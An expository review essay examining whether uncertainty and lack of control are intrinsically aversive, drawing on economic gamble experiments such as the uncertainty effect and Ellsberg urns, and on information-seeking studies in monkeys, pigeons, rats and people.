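# Whether uncertainty and lack of control are intrinsically aversive: experiments on people, animals and artificial agents

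## The two claims and how an experiment could test them

People and many animals tend to avoid situations they cannot predict or influence. Economists study this tendency by having people choose between gambles and sure payments. Psychologists study it by asking people to rate their pain and distress, and by giving rats, dogs or people electric shocks with or without a warning, and with or without a way to stop them. Two claims recur in this research. The first is that people and animals dislike uncertainty for itself, so that not knowing what will happen is unpleasant even when knowing would not help them. The second is that they dislike lack of control for itself, so that an event they cannot influence is worse than an otherwise identical event that they can.

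Both claims have prominent defenders. In *The Relationship Between Uncertainty and Affect*, Anderson, Carleton and colleagues (2019) reviewed the main psychological theories of how uncertainty affects feeling, and found that the theorists who address the link directly all treat uncertainty as inherently aversive. Carleton also holds that fear of the unknown may be the fundamental human fear. Leotti, Iyengar and Ochsner (2010) argued in *Born to Choose* that the desire for control is innate. Hyvärinen (2022) leans towards both claims in *Painful intelligence*, a book that explains human suffering through the theory of artificial intelligence. In the chapter *Threat as anticipation of possible frustration*, he suggests giving an artificial agent a negative internal reward whenever it is in a very uncertain state.

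This agreement is weak evidence, because most of the theorists set out to explain negative feelings. Anderson and colleagues point out that none of the theories explains why people read mystery novels, watch sport and gamble, or why they often enjoy these things less once they know the outcome.

### Uncertainty, unpredictability and lack of control

An agent is uncertain when it does not know which of several outcomes will occur or has occurred. A patient whose test result lies in a sealed envelope is uncertain even though the result is already settled. Risk is uncertainty in which the agent knows the probabilities of the outcomes, as in roulette. Ambiguity is uncertainty in which the agent does not know them, as when someone draws from an urn of red and black balls without knowing the proportions.

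Anderson and colleagues define uncertainty more narrowly, as the conscious awareness of one's own ignorance. A patient who doesn't know that a result is pending is ignorant but not uncertain in this sense, and so has no uncertainty to dislike. This definition suits people, who can report what they are aware of, but is hard to apply to a rat.

Unpredictability is the absence of reliable information about whether, when or how strongly an event will occur. Lack of control is a situation in which nothing the agent does changes the probability or the features of an outcome. Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023), in *From helplessness to controllability*, give an exact criterion. Take the probability of the outcome if the animal performs some act, and the probability of the same outcome if it does not:

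P(outcome | act) = P(outcome | no act)

An animal has no control over an outcome if, for every act open to it, the outcome is equally likely whether or not it performs the act. If the two probabilities differ for even one act, the animal can make the outcome more or less likely by performing that act or holding back from it.

Unpredictability and lack of control often occur together, but each can occur without the other. In an early experiment that Baratta and colleagues describe, dogs went through 64 trials in which the experimenters paired a tone with a shock to the feet. The dogs could learn from the tone that a shock was coming but could do nothing about it, so the shock was predictable and uncontrollable. In contrast, an animal that can end each shock by pressing a panel, but gets no warning of the next one, controls how long the shock lasts but cannot predict when it starts.

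An experiment that changes uncertainty and control at the same time cannot show which change the subject dislikes. Leotti and colleagues cite work on four-month-old infants who had learned that their own behaviour produced a reward. When the experimenters cut the link, the infants reacted with negative emotion even if the rewards kept coming. The infants may have disliked losing control, but they probably also lost a good cue to when the reward would arrive, because their own movement no longer produced it.

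### Measuring uncertainty in bits

Entropy puts a number on uncertainty. The measure goes back to Shannon, in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, which appeared in 1948. For an event that happens with probability p and otherwise does not, it is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

and the unit is the bit. A certain outcome has an entropy of 0. A fair coin, with p = 0.5, has an entropy of 1 bit, the highest value that two outcomes allow. An event with a 90% chance comes to 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or about 0.47 bits.

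Because the formula contains only probabilities, it helps separate a dislike of uncertainty from a dislike of what may happen. A 10% chance of a shock and a 90% chance of a shock have the same entropy, 0.47 bits, though the second brings nine times as many shocks on average. If distress depends on uncertainty, it should peak at a 50% chance and fall equally on both sides, but if it depends on expected harm, it should keep rising until the shock is certain.

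Entropy also leaves out the size of the stakes. A coin toss for 0 or 10 dollars and one for 4 or 6 dollars both have an entropy of 1 bit and an average prize of 5 dollars, yet most people would call the first riskier. "More uncertain" can therefore mean a higher entropy or a wider spread of outcomes, and a subject may dislike one but not the other.

### Intrinsic aversion and instrumental cost

Philosophers have long distinguished the value a thing has "in itself", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* puts it, from the value it has through something else. A similar distinction applies to uncertainty and lack of control. Intrinsic aversion is dislike of either state for itself, which remains when the state's consequences for later outcomes are held constant. Instrumental harm is the harm either state does by making later outcomes worse.

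Nobody disputes that uncertainty and lack of control do instrumental harm. A traveller who does not know whether her train leaves at eight or at nine has to be at the station by eight, and may lose an hour. *Threat as anticipation of possible frustration* points out that an agent that is unsure of the state of the world has more trouble reaching its goals. *Internality and the internalisation of failure* defines controllability as the extent to which available actions lead quickly, reliably and with few resources to desired outcomes, and adds that an uncontrollable environment may be harmless until the next threat or opportunity. An experiment has to test whether any dislike remains once these harms are removed. For example, would the traveller still pay to know the time of the train if she had to spend the whole morning at the station anyway?

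A dislike of uncertainty can have evolved because uncertainty was harmful and still be intrinsic in the sense that matters here. Uncertainty may have harmed our ancestors so regularly that natural selection favoured those who found it unpleasant. Anderson and colleagues describe one way this could happen. If overlooking a threat does far more harm than a false alarm, it is safer to treat every doubtful sign as a threat. Leotti and colleagues similarly suggest that organisms have adapted to find control rewarding and its absence aversive because a sense of control buffers them against stress. In both cases the dislike exists because of consequences, but an individual can feel it without thinking of consequences or facing any. In the same way, the taste for sweetness presumably evolved because sugar supplies energy, but people still enjoy sweeteners that supply none.

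Habits learned within one lifetime are harder to distinguish from intrinsic aversion. A rat that has often met bad outcomes after uncertain cues may avoid such a cue even in a test where it is harmless. A short test cannot show whether this avoidance is learned or intrinsic, but a long one might, because avoidance learned from bad outcomes should fade once those outcomes stop.

### Five rival explanations

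At least five other things can make a subject prefer certainty or control without any dislike of uncertainty or lack of control as such.

The most obvious alternative explanation is that uncertainty and lack of control lead to worse later decisions. Someone who knows what is coming can prepare for it, and someone with control can use it to get a better result. To rule this out for uncertainty, an experimenter offers non-instrumental information, which tells the agent about an outcome but cannot help the agent change it. This is fairly easy with money, because the computer can draw the prize first and then show it to the subject either immediately or ten minutes later. It is difficult with pain, because a warned person can tense a muscle and a warned rat can shift its feet, and either may reduce the pain. To rule it out for control, the experimenter keeps the outcomes equal with and without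 control. A yoked design does this by giving two subjects identical events while only one of them can control the events.

Someone who does not mind uncertainty can show the same preference if each extra unit of reward is worth less to them than the last. *Threat as anticipation of possible frustration* gives the example of a person who would rather have 4 pieces of chocolate for sure than an even chance of 10 pieces or none. The gamble yields 5 pieces on average, so the paper describes this person as giving up one piece to reduce uncertainty. But suppose each of the first five pieces gives one unit of enjoyment and each further piece only 0.6. Ten pieces are then worth 8 units, so the gamble is worth 4 units on average, the same as 4 pieces for sure. The person would therefore accept one piece fewer on average even if they were indifferent to uncertainty. Pain can have a similar effect.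 If a strong shock is more than twice as bad as one of half the strength, the weaker shock for sure is better than an even chance of the strong shock or none.

One design rules out this explanation by keeping the rewards and their probabilities identical in both options and varying only when the subject learns the result. Another compares a gamble with its own worst prize. A gamble that pays at least 50 dollars is worth at least 50 dollars to a person, however little they value the extra reward, so someone who will pay less for the gamble than for the 50 dollars must have some other reason for doing so.

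A third possibility is that uncertain people expect something worse. Anderson and colleagues think that uncertainty leads people to imagine possible outcomes, with a bias towards bad ones, and that these imagined outcomes make uncertainty unpleasant. Survey evidence fits this quite well. In *Uncertainty Makes Me Emotional*, Morriss, Tupitsa and colleagues (2022) questioned 231 people online and found that uncertainty went mostly with fear and anxiety, but that the emotions varied with whether people anticipated a good or bad outcome. In *Intolerance of uncertainty heightens negative emotional states and dampens positive emotional states*, respondents reported an average of 2.22 out of five negative emotions when the outcome might be bad and 0.58 when it might be good. They reported 2.03 under ambiguity (unknown odds) and 0.88 under risk (known odds). This explanation predicts that gap, because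 unknown odds leave more room for pessimism, but a simple dislike of ambiguity would produce it too.

Stating the probabilities therefore helps, but people may not really believe that a 10% chance is only 10%. In a better design, experimenters also ask subjects what they expect, and then vary expectation precision, which is how narrowly a person's expectation is concentrated around one value. They might tell one group that a heat pulse will feel like a 5 on a ten-point scale, and another that it will fall anywhere between 2 and 8. If both groups expect a 5 on average, pessimism cannot explain a difference between them.

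The effects of waiting can also be confused with those of uncertainty, because an uncertain period usually involves waiting, and people look forward to good things and dread bad ones. Someone who is certain to get an injection, for example, may want it over with to shorten the dread. To separate the two effects, an experimenter keeps the delay before the outcome equal in all conditions and includes one in which the same bad outcome is certain. Comparing good prospects with bad ones also helps. If people only dislike uncertainty, they should want early news equally in both cases, provided the entropy is the same. People who savour good news and dread bad news may want to hear early about a likely prize but put off hearing about a likely shock.

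Finally, subjects may misunderstand the offer or distrust it. A dishonest experimenter can cheat more easily with a gamble than with a sure payment, and more easily still with an urn of unknown contents. Experimenters can reduce distrust by letting subjects pick the winning colour and make the draw themselves. They can address confusion by asking comprehension questions, or by describing the sure payment in equally complicated terms, as a lottery in which both tickets carry the same prize. If people avoid that lottery too, they were put off by the wording rather than the uncertainty. Animals receive no instructions, so they need long training, and the experimenter needs evidence that they have learned what each option brings.

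A similar problem arises with control, because people misjudge how much of it they have. Leotti and colleagues report that healthy people tend to overestimate their influence over chance events when they have a choice to make. *Distinct trajectories of perceived control over aversive stimulation predict affective reactions* reports that perceived control predicted how people felt about a stressor beyond what their actual control predicted. An experimenter who varies control without asking subjects how much they think they have may be comparing two groups whose beliefs hardly differ.

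Few designs rule out all five explanations at once. For example, showing people a prize they cannot change, either early or late, rules out both worse decisions and diminishing value, but not the pleasure of looking forward to the prize.

### What a price and a pain rating measure

Willingness to pay is the most an agent gives up, in money, food, water or added pain, to get one option instead of another. With people, an experimenter can find it by offering the same gamble against a rising series of sure amounts and noting where the person switches from the gamble to the sure amount. The switching point gives the risk premium, which is the gamble's expected value minus the sure amount judged equally good. Someone who finds 4 pieces of chocolate as good as the gamble above has a risk premium of one piece. With rats, the experimenter can gradually add shocks to the preferred option, or take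 food away from it, until the rat stops choosing it.

The price people will pay for an option is the best single measure in this field, because it is hard to fake and easy to compare. But people pay for the whole option, so the price reflects every difference between it and the alternative, including all five of the factors just described. Even a price unaffected by those factors would show only what people prefer, not how they feel, and the two can conflict. Anderson and colleagues describe an experiment in which some participants knew which gift they would get and others knew only that it would be one of two. The uncertain participants stayed in a good mood longer, even compared with participants who knew they would get both gifts. Yet when the researchers asked people which situation they would prefer, more of them chose certainty.

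Pain ratings come closer to measuring feeling. Researchers often ask people to rate both intensity, which is how strong the pain is, and unpleasantness, which is how much it bothers them. The difference is like that between how loud a noise is and how annoying it is. If people dislike lack of control for itself, we would expect it to raise unpleasantness ratings first, and it might not change intensity ratings at all.

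Both ratings, however, measure only the pain. A person can hate the minutes of not knowing and still rate the shock the same as someone who was warned. Nor would a higher rating prove that uncertainty is aversive in itself, because uncertainty may amplify whatever a person is already feeling. Anderson and colleagues report four studies in which participants watched film clips while repeating phrases such as "I'm not sure what's happening" or "I see what's happening". The uncertain phrases made people feel worse about the unpleasant films and better about the pleasant ones. An experiment that used only unpleasant films would have found that uncertainty makes people feel worse. Most experiments on pain include no pleasant stimulus, so they can't rule out this kind of amplification.

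## Paying to avoid a gamble

Economists call people risk averse if they would accept a sure amount smaller than a gamble's average payoff to avoid the gamble. In *Threat as anticipation of possible frustration*, Hyvärinen calls risk aversion one of the most robust findings in research on economic decisions and suggests that it arises because uncertainty is unpleasant in itself. In his main example, a person chooses 4 sure pieces of chocolate over an even chance of 10 or none. The gamble yields 5 pieces on average, so the person gives up one piece, the risk premium, to avoid it.

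### Diminishing value

Diminishing value alone can produce this choice, and a formula shows how large a premium it leads to. Economists call the worth of an outcome to a person its utility. To value a gamble, they multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability and add up the results, which gives the gamble's expected utility. Suppose the utility of chocolate is the square root of the number of pieces:

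Gamble: 0.5 × √10 + 0.5 × √0 ≈ 1.58

4 pieces for sure: √4 = 2

This person takes the 4 pieces, and would take any other sure amount above 2.5 pieces, because √2.5 is about 1.58. Their risk premium is therefore 2.5 pieces, more than twice what Hyvärinen's example requires. A curve that bends less, with the number of pieces raised to the power of 0.76 instead of 0.5, gives a premium of almost exactly one piece. Both formulas produce these premiums without a penalty for uncertainty.

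Hyvärinen also describes a gamble with a 50% chance of 11 pieces, a 49% chance of nothing and a 1% chance of a 50-piece fine. It too yields 5 pieces on average, and its entropy is 1.07 bits, compared with 1 bit for the original gamble. He still expects a human-like agent to avoid it because of the fine. That seems right, but the agent would then be avoiding it mainly because of the possible large loss, not the extra 0.07 bits of uncertainty.

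Animals are often risk averse too, but foraging experiments suggest that their choices depend on what the food is worth to them. In 1980 Caraco and colleagues let small birds called yellow-eyed juncos choose between a fixed number of seeds and a varying number with the same average. Birds getting enough food to meet their energy needs preferred the fixed number, while birds getting too little preferred the varying one. A bird that would starve on the average amount can survive only by getting more, so it does better to take the varying number. A 1996 review by Kacelnik and Bateson found that animals tended to avoid variation in the amount of food but to prefer variation in the delay before it arrived. If animals have a general dislike of uncertainty, hunger or the chance of a quick meal can outweigh it.

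### Why small gambles need another explanation

Diminishing value explains why people refuse large gambles, but it explains their refusal of small ones badly, as the economist Matthew Rabin proved in 2000. Suppose someone would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110, however rich they were. If diminishing value is their only reason, the next $110 must be worth less to them than the last $100 they already have. On average, then, a dollar of that $110 is worth less than ten elevenths (100/110) as much as a dollar of that $100. Since a dollar never gains value as wealth rises, the dollar at the top of this $210 range must also be worth less than ten elevenths as much as the dollar at the bottom.

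The person refuses the gamble at every level of wealth, so the same proportional drop occurs with each further $210. After 50 such steps, when the person is $10,500 richer, an extra dollar is worth less than 1% of what it was worth at the start. Even an enormous prize therefore adds little, while each dollar lost hurts more than the one before. By Rabin's calibration theorem, this person must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum, however large, which is absurd. Similarly, someone who always refuses an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning $1,050 must refuse an even chance of losing $20,000 or winning any sum.

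The result is almost as absurd if the person refuses the small gamble only when they own less than $300,000. With $290,000, they would still have to turn down an even chance of losing $2,000 or winning $12 million. This addresses the objection from some economists that no reasonable person would refuse the small gamble at every level of wealth.

So people who refuse small gambles must have some other reason. A dislike of uncertainty could explain it. The $100 gamble gains only $5 on average, so anyone who would pay more than $5 to avoid the uncertainty would refuse. Loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains, explains the refusal equally well. Someone who counts losses double treats the gamble as an even chance of losing $200 or winning $110, and so refuses it.

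Loss aversion explains why people refuse these gambles only if it is combined with narrow framing, which means judging each gamble on its own instead of together with one's wealth and other gambles. A hundred of these gambles gain $500 on average and lose money overall only about 31% of the time. Someone who counts losses double should accept the whole set, but will refuse every gamble if they consider them one at a time. Neither loss aversion nor narrow framing involves disliking uncertainty for its own sake.

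### Bidding less for a lottery than for its worst prize

Neither diminishing value nor loss aversion can make a gamble worth less than its worst prize, so comparing the gamble with that prize avoids both problems. Gneezy, List and Wu made this comparison in *The Uncertainty Effect* (2006), using experiments with more than 1,000 participants in total. They asked some people for the most they would pay for a $50 gift certificate from the bookshop Barnes & Noble, and others for the most they would pay for a lottery ticket with an even chance of winning a $50 or a $100 certificate.

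People offered less for the lottery than for the $50 certificate. In one experiment they offered an average of $16.12 for the lottery and $26.10 for the certificate, and in another about $28 and $38. The lower prices probably come from the version with hypothetical questions, because Rydval, Ortmann and colleagues (2009) point out in *How certain is the uncertainty effect?* that Gneezy's participants gave much lower prices when no real money was involved. In the real-money version, the experimenters carried out one participant's decision per session.

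Gneezy and colleagues called the result the uncertainty effect, and also found it with postponed cash payments, sports cards and work. With gift certificates, it appeared at odds of 50–50 and 60–40 but not when the odds were more unequal. We would expect this if people dislike uncertainty in proportion to entropy, which is 1 bit at 50–50 and 0.97 bits at 60–40. The researchers suggested that people start from the average face value of the prizes, here $75, and then subtract a large amount for risk.

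A low bid for the lottery could have a cause other than dislike of uncertainty, because the $50 certificate may disappoint people who have heard about the $100 one but not people who have seen only the $50 one. Simonsohn (2008), in *Direct-Risk-Aversion*, removed this difference by telling both groups about the better prize, and the effect remained. He estimated that people valued a lottery at 66% of its worst prize, and that at least 62% of them showed the effect. He concluded that people have a direct distaste for uncertainty, separate from any loss or diminishing value.

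No one priced both options, so he worked out the minimum share of people who showed the effect by comparing the two groups' whole range of bids. If, say, 80% of one group bid less than $30 for the lottery and only 18% of the other group bid less than $30 for the certificate, then at least 62% of people in general must value the lottery below $30 and the certificate at $30 or more.

In *Why are lotteries valued less?* (2012), Newman and Mochon found the effect even when the two prizes had the same value, and also in an airline promotion that never used the word "lottery". They took this as support for direct risk aversion. But when two prizes are equally valuable, it hardly matters which one a person gets, so a large drop in what people would pay suggests that something other than the uncertain outcome put them off.

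### Wording, labels and odd procedures

The simplest alternative explanation is that people misread the gamble. Someone who skims a description of a 50% chance of one certificate and a 50% chance of another may think the ticket can win nothing. Keren and Willemsen tested people's comprehension in 2009. According to Rydval and colleagues, only 29–43% passed when the description resembled the original, but 69–87% passed when it mentioned a coin flip or a spinning wheel, and the effect seemed to occur only among people who failed. Other evidence conflicts with this. In one of Simonsohn's experiments, between 79% and 92% of participants passed, depending on the test. In *When Risk is Weird* (2016), Mislavsky and Simonsohn reanalysed Keren and Willemsen's raw data and found that a substantial share of participants did show the effect.

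Rydval and colleagues made the gamble almost impossible to misread. In front of students in Prague, an experimenter put two gift certificates into a bag, one worth twice as much as the other, and showed how a person would draw one. With real money at stake, students offered on average 84% of the cheaper certificate's face value for a draw from the bag, while other students offered only 63% for the cheaper certificate itself. The gap was similar when the questions were hypothetical (88% against 69%). The real prizes were worth only about $10 and $20, and the certificates and country also differed from the original study, so Rydval and colleagues do not claim that misreading caused the original result. But a strong and general dislike of uncertainty should have lowered offers for the draw in this experiment too.

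More recent evidence suggests that the effect is real but smaller when the lottery is explained more clearly. In Ahler and Sood's *Is an Uncertain Prospect Less Preferred Than Its Worst Possible Outcome?* (2023), people made a hypothetical choice. 37% took $25 in cash over a $50 Amazon gift card, but 62% took the cash over a lottery for a $50 or a $100 card. Adding a sentence to explain that everyone would get at least a $50 card cut the 62% to 45%.

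In their next survey, 24% of people chose the cash over the sure card and 40% chose it over the lottery. When the lottery was described as one in which 50 of every 100 players win a $50 card and the other 50 win a $100 card, only 21% chose the cash over it. With small real bonuses, the effect reversed. 64% took 25 cents over a 50-cent card, but only 48% took 25 cents over a coin toss for a 50-cent or a one-dollar card. Players are just as uncertain about which prize they will get under the clearer wordings, so uncertainty alone can't explain the original result.

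The way a gamble is labelled affects how much people will pay for it, even when they understand what is on offer. In *Framing Influences Willingness to Pay but Not Willingness to Accept* (2013), Yang, Vosgerau and Loewenstein described the same even chance of a $10 or a $20 gift card either as a lottery ticket or as a gift card of uncertain value. Participants who knew the worst prize offered an average of $5.68 for the "lottery ticket" and $9.52 for the "gift card". Five participants, picked at random, could buy with real money.

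Yang and colleagues then asked buyers and sellers for hypothetical prices for an even chance of a $50 or $100 gift certificate. Buyers offered $25.60 when it was called a lottery ticket and $42.64 when it was called a gift certificate. People who imagined that they already owned it asked for about $50 under either name. Direct risk aversion doesn't easily explain this, because an owner who dislikes uncertainty should be willing to sell the ticket for less. Yang and colleagues think that buyers are guarding against a bad deal. Raising the top prize from $100 to $200 hardly changed what buyers offered but raised the sellers' average price from $50 to $74. Buyers seem to focus on the worst outcome and on any hint of risk in the name.

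In a further experiment with 605 participants, people also offered less for a lottery ticket guaranteed to yield a $50 certificate than for the certificate itself. When the risky and the sure option had the same kind of label, people generally offered at least as much for the risky one. The researchers acknowledge that labels do not explain everything. In Newman and Mochon's airline promotion, for example, people offered less for a coach ticket with a 50% chance of a free upgrade to first class than for a plain coach ticket, although neither description sounds like gambling.

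Simonsohn later doubted that his experiments had measured a dislike of uncertainty. He and Mislavsky noticed that people in the sure condition bought a gift card, while people in the risky condition had to buy a coin flip or a ticket for no obvious reason. To separate this oddness from the risk, they added a condition that was odd but riskless. People could pay to open a locked box that held a $50 card, or buy a token that they could exchange for one. In the risky versions, the box or token was equally likely to yield a $50 or a $100 card.

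| Experiment | $50 card bought directly | $50 card for sure, by box or token | $50 or $100 card, by box or token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token, hypothetical | $43.50 | $31.64 | $37.23 |
| Box, hypothetical | $43.50 | $29.44 | $25.23 |
| Box, real money | $38.70 | $30.47 | $39.24 |

People would pay $8 to $14 less when they had to buy a box or a token, even though they knew exactly what they would get. Adding risk to the same procedure made no statistically significant difference in either hypothetical case. With real money, people paid more for the risky box than for the sure one, and not much less than the roughly $46 that someone indifferent to risk would pay.

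Mislavsky and Simonsohn acknowledge that their design lacks a gamble that people would find normal. Oddness might therefore magnify a dislike of risk instead of producing the same effect on its own. They doubt that anyone could easily add a normal gamble, because a riskless option looks odd where risk is normal. People they surveyed rated a coin flip that paid the same prize for heads and tails as odder than a real gamble. Oddness could also explain part of Yang and colleagues' result, since a lottery ticket with a guaranteed prize is an odd thing to sell.

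How researchers ask for a preference also matters. In *The Uncertain Value of Uncertainty*, Moon and Nelson (2015) report seven studies in which the apparent dislike of risk appeared when people had to name a price but not when they chose between options, although Gneezy's team and Ahler and Sood did find it in choices. The uncertainty effect seems to be weak evidence for intrinsic aversion. Several teams have reproduced it, but changes in wording, label or procedure can remove most or all of it even when the uncertainty stays the same.

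### Ambiguity and distrust

People avoid gambles more strongly when they do not know the odds. In a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people prefer to draw from the first urn, whether the prize is for drawing red or black.

No single belief about the second urn justifies both choices. Someone who prefers the known urn for both bets would have to believe that the second urn holds fewer than 50 red balls and fewer than 50 black balls, but it holds 100 balls. Economists call this preference for known odds ambiguity aversion. It looks like a dislike of not knowing, because someone who considers red and black equally likely has the same chance of winning with either urn.

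People may also avoid the second urn because they distrust the experimenter. An experimenter who fills that urn and chooses the winning colour could make that colour scarce each time. Someone who suspects this can sensibly avoid the urn in both bets, because its contents could differ between them. If they may choose the colour themselves, they can toss a coin to decide between red and black, which makes their chance of winning exactly 50% whatever the urn contains. If someone understands this and still pays to avoid the second urn, that is stronger evidence that they dislike ambiguity for itself.

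Mislavsky and Simonsohn connect the urns with their locked boxes. In both cases people lack information that seems relevant. This may make them less confident in their decision, or lead them to suspect that the other side knows more and will exploit it. Outside the laboratory this suspicion is often correct, since sellers who conceal the odds usually do so because the odds are bad for the buyer. People may therefore bring a useful habit of avoiding unknown odds into an experiment where nobody is trying to cheat them. Ambiguity aversion would then be a response to the harm that ignorance usually causes, even when it costs the participant money.

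### When uncertainty motivates or pleases

Shops sometimes do better by making a promotion uncertain. Mazar, Shampanier and Ariely, whose work Mislavsky and Simonsohn cite, found that consumers preferred a 10% chance of getting a product free to a certain 10% discount. In a study that Yang and colleagues describe, Goldsmith and Amir asked people about buying a six-pack of soft drinks that came with free chocolates. People were as likely to buy when the chocolates might be either expensive or ordinary as when they were certain to be expensive. The uncertain offer lost this advantage when the researchers encouraged people to think about the probabilities, which suggests that many had assumed they would get the better gift. This optimism is the opposite of the pessimism that could explain avoidance of uncertainty, and neither involves a feeling about uncertainty itself.

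An uncertain reward can motivate people more than a guarantee of its best outcome. In 2015 Shen, Fishbach and Hsee reported an experiment in which people tried to drink 1.4 litres of water within two minutes. The researchers promised some participants $2 and told others they would get either $1 or $2. Of those offered the uncertain reward, 70% finished the water, compared with 43% of those promised $2. Optimism cannot explain this difference, because even a complete optimist could expect no more than $2. Uncertainty must have added something, perhaps the excitement of a game. The researchers found this advantage when people concentrated on the task of winning the reward, but not when they concentrated on the reward itself. People who name a price for a lottery are presumably thinking about the prize, so their low bids need not conflict with this result.

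Uncertainty can also prolong pleasure after a good event. In a 2005 study, Wilson and colleagues gave students in a library cards with a dollar coin attached. The cards carried much the same text, but some arranged it under questions such as "Who are we?" and "Why do we do this?", which made the gift seem explained. About five minutes later, students whose cards lacked the questions were in a better mood. Other students predicted that the card with the questions would please them more. Wilson and colleagues argue that people get used to an event faster once they have made sense of it.

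These students already had the dollar and were uncertain only about why they had been given it, so they had no bad outcome to fear. People gambling for prizes, however, can be disappointed. The result is hard to reconcile with the view that every kind of uncertainty is unpleasant, but it leaves open whether people dislike waiting to learn which of two outcomes they will get.

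## Paying to learn early an outcome that cannot be changed

A more direct test of whether people dislike waiting in uncertainty is to fix the outcome and its probability, and let people choose only how soon they learn the result. Early news is then non-instrumental information, so if people give up part of a prize to get it, neither diminishing value nor better decisions can explain the choice.

A taste for gambling cannot explain choosing advance information either, because the information doesn't change the drinks, only how long the monkey spends not knowing what it will get. *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards* (Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka, 2009) points out that monkeys often choose a drink of variable size over one of fixed size. They may do so because they like uncertainty, or simply because they focus more on the large drinks.

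The pleasure of looking forward to a prize remains a possible reason for wanting early news.

### Monkeys that give up water

Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka trained two macaque monkeys to choose between two coloured targets by looking at one of them. A few seconds later the monkey got a big or a small drink of water, each with a 50% chance whichever target it had chosen. After one colour, a symbol appeared whose shape showed which drink was coming. After the other colour, the symbol was random. Within days one monkey was choosing the informative colour about 80% of the time, and the other nearly always.

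The information could still have been slightly useful, because a monkey that knows a big drink is coming might tense its cheek muscles and enjoy the water more. The researchers therefore ran a second version in which an informative symbol always appeared well before the water, and the monkeys chose only whether to see it immediately or after a delay. Both monkeys preferred to see it immediately. When the researchers swapped the meanings of the colours, both switched to the newly informative one.

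The researchers also recorded 47 cells that they took to be dopamine neurons, which fire a burst when events turn out better than expected and briefly stop firing when they turn out worse. These neurons responded this way to the symbols for big and small drinks. They also tended to fire more when only the informative target was available and less when only the random one was. This difference was larger in the monkey with the stronger preference for information. In the other monkey, it was larger on days when the monkey chose information more often. The neurons therefore seem to respond to how much the monkey wants the information, but this doesn't explain why it wants it.

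Other monkeys gave up water for such information. Blanchard, Hayden and Bromberg-Martin (2015), in *Orbitofrontal cortex uses distinct codes for different choice attributes*, let them choose between gambles that did or did not come with early news of the result. According to the University of Rochester, the monkeys would accept a gamble with about 25% less water if they did not have to wait for the result. Blanchard and colleagues also recorded neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes that helps to evaluate options. These neurons represented information and water separately, so the brain does not seem to treat the two as a single kind of reward at every stage.

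### Birds that give up most of their food

Pigeons give up far more for early information. In a 2010 experiment by Stagner and Zentall, one option gave a 20% chance of food and a signal that showed straight away whether food was coming. The other gave a 50% chance and no useful signal. The pigeons preferred the 20% option, and so gave up 60% of the food they could have had. *Paradoxical choice and the reinforcing value of information* (Ajuwon, Ojeda and colleagues, 2022) cites later work in which pigeons and starlings gave up 80%.

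Another pigeon experiment counts against reading this as an extreme dislike of uncertainty. *The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice* (Iigaya, Story and colleagues, 2016) discusses birds that chose between certain food and a signalled 50% chance of food. When the wait between the choice and the food was long enough, some birds preferred the 50% chance. A bird that only wanted to avoid uncertainty would have taken the certain food. Some of these birds also pecked eagerly between the signal for food and its arrival, but stayed fairly quiet while waiting for food that had been certain from the start.

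Foraging habits may explain part of the birds' behaviour. A predator that learns its prey will escape can abandon the chase and spend the time on something else. Vasconcelos and colleagues, whose work Ajuwon and colleagues describe, suggest that birds therefore ignore the time after bad news when they judge how quickly an option yields food. If any food arrives ten seconds after the choice, a signalled 10% chance seems to yield one meal every ten seconds, because the bird leaves out the nine waits that followed bad news. An unsignalled 50% chance yields one meal every twenty seconds. A bird that judged options in this way would choose the 10% chance and lose most of its food, even if it didn't dislike uncertainty. The rule cannot explain everything, however, because it predicts no preference between a signalled 50% chance and certain food, which would both seem to yield one meal every ten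 seconds.

### Rats that hear only the bad news

If animals want to escape uncertainty, they should welcome bad news as much as good news, since both remove the uncertainty. Under an older explanation, called conditioned reinforcement, a signal that regularly comes before food becomes rewarding itself, as a clicker does for a dog in training, while a signal that no food is coming should repel the animal. Animals would then choose the informative option because the good signal attracts them more than the bad signal repels them.

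Ajuwon and colleagues tested this by removing one signal at a time. Their 24 rats chose between two levers, each of which gave food half the time after ten seconds. Pressing one lever produced sounds that told the rat nothing. What the other lever produced depended on the group:

| Sound before food | Sound before no food | Choice of informative lever at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 99.8% |
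| Yes | No, silence | 98.8% |
| No, silence | Yes | 90% |

The rats developed a strong preference even when the only sound signalled bad news. This fits a wish to escape uncertainty and contradicts the simplest version of conditioned reinforcement. But the rats without a sound for good news developed the preference more slowly, although their signals removed just as much uncertainty.

A rat that hears a sound whenever food is not coming can learn that silence means food. The rats in this group evidently did, because they spent 1.76 of the ten seconds with their heads in the food tray during silence and 0.70 seconds when the sound was on. They could therefore look forward to food just as the other rats did, so we can't tell from this experiment whether they chose the lever for the information or because the silence was pleasant.

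In older experiments of this kind, by contrast, pigeons generally would not keep working for a signal that appeared only before bad outcomes. Roper and Zentall also found that pigeons' preference for the informative option was not strongest when the odds were even and uncertainty was greatest.

Rats are less willing than birds to give up food to learn an outcome early. Ajuwon and colleagues report that rats sometimes give up at least 20% of their food, but several studies found no preference for the informative option when it yielded less food. Using smells as signals, Bussell, Badman and colleagues (2023) found that mice would give up water to learn about a reward they couldn't influence (*Representations of information value in mouse orbitofrontal cortex during information seeking*). However, the review *To know or not to know?* reports that one species of fish showed no preference for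 the informative option, although the fish had learned what each option brought.

### What people pay

People pay for useless news even when the experimenter tells them it is useless. Bennett, Bode and colleagues (2016), in *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, gave 40 people a long series of lotteries, each with an even chance of winning 20 cents or nothing. In the 18 seconds before each result, participants watched five cards turn over, one every three seconds. They could choose cards whose majority colour revealed the result, or cards that looked the same but revealed nothing. The informative cards cost 0, 1, 3 or 5 cents. The experimenters deducted this only from a win, so nobody could lose money by choosing them.

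Participants strongly preferred the informative cards when they were free, and bought them less often as the price rose. On average, they gave up 2.87% of their available winnings, roughly a quarter of the 11% or so they would have given up by always choosing the informative cards. Their interest did not fade over the experiment's seven blocks, so they were probably not just checking how the lottery worked.

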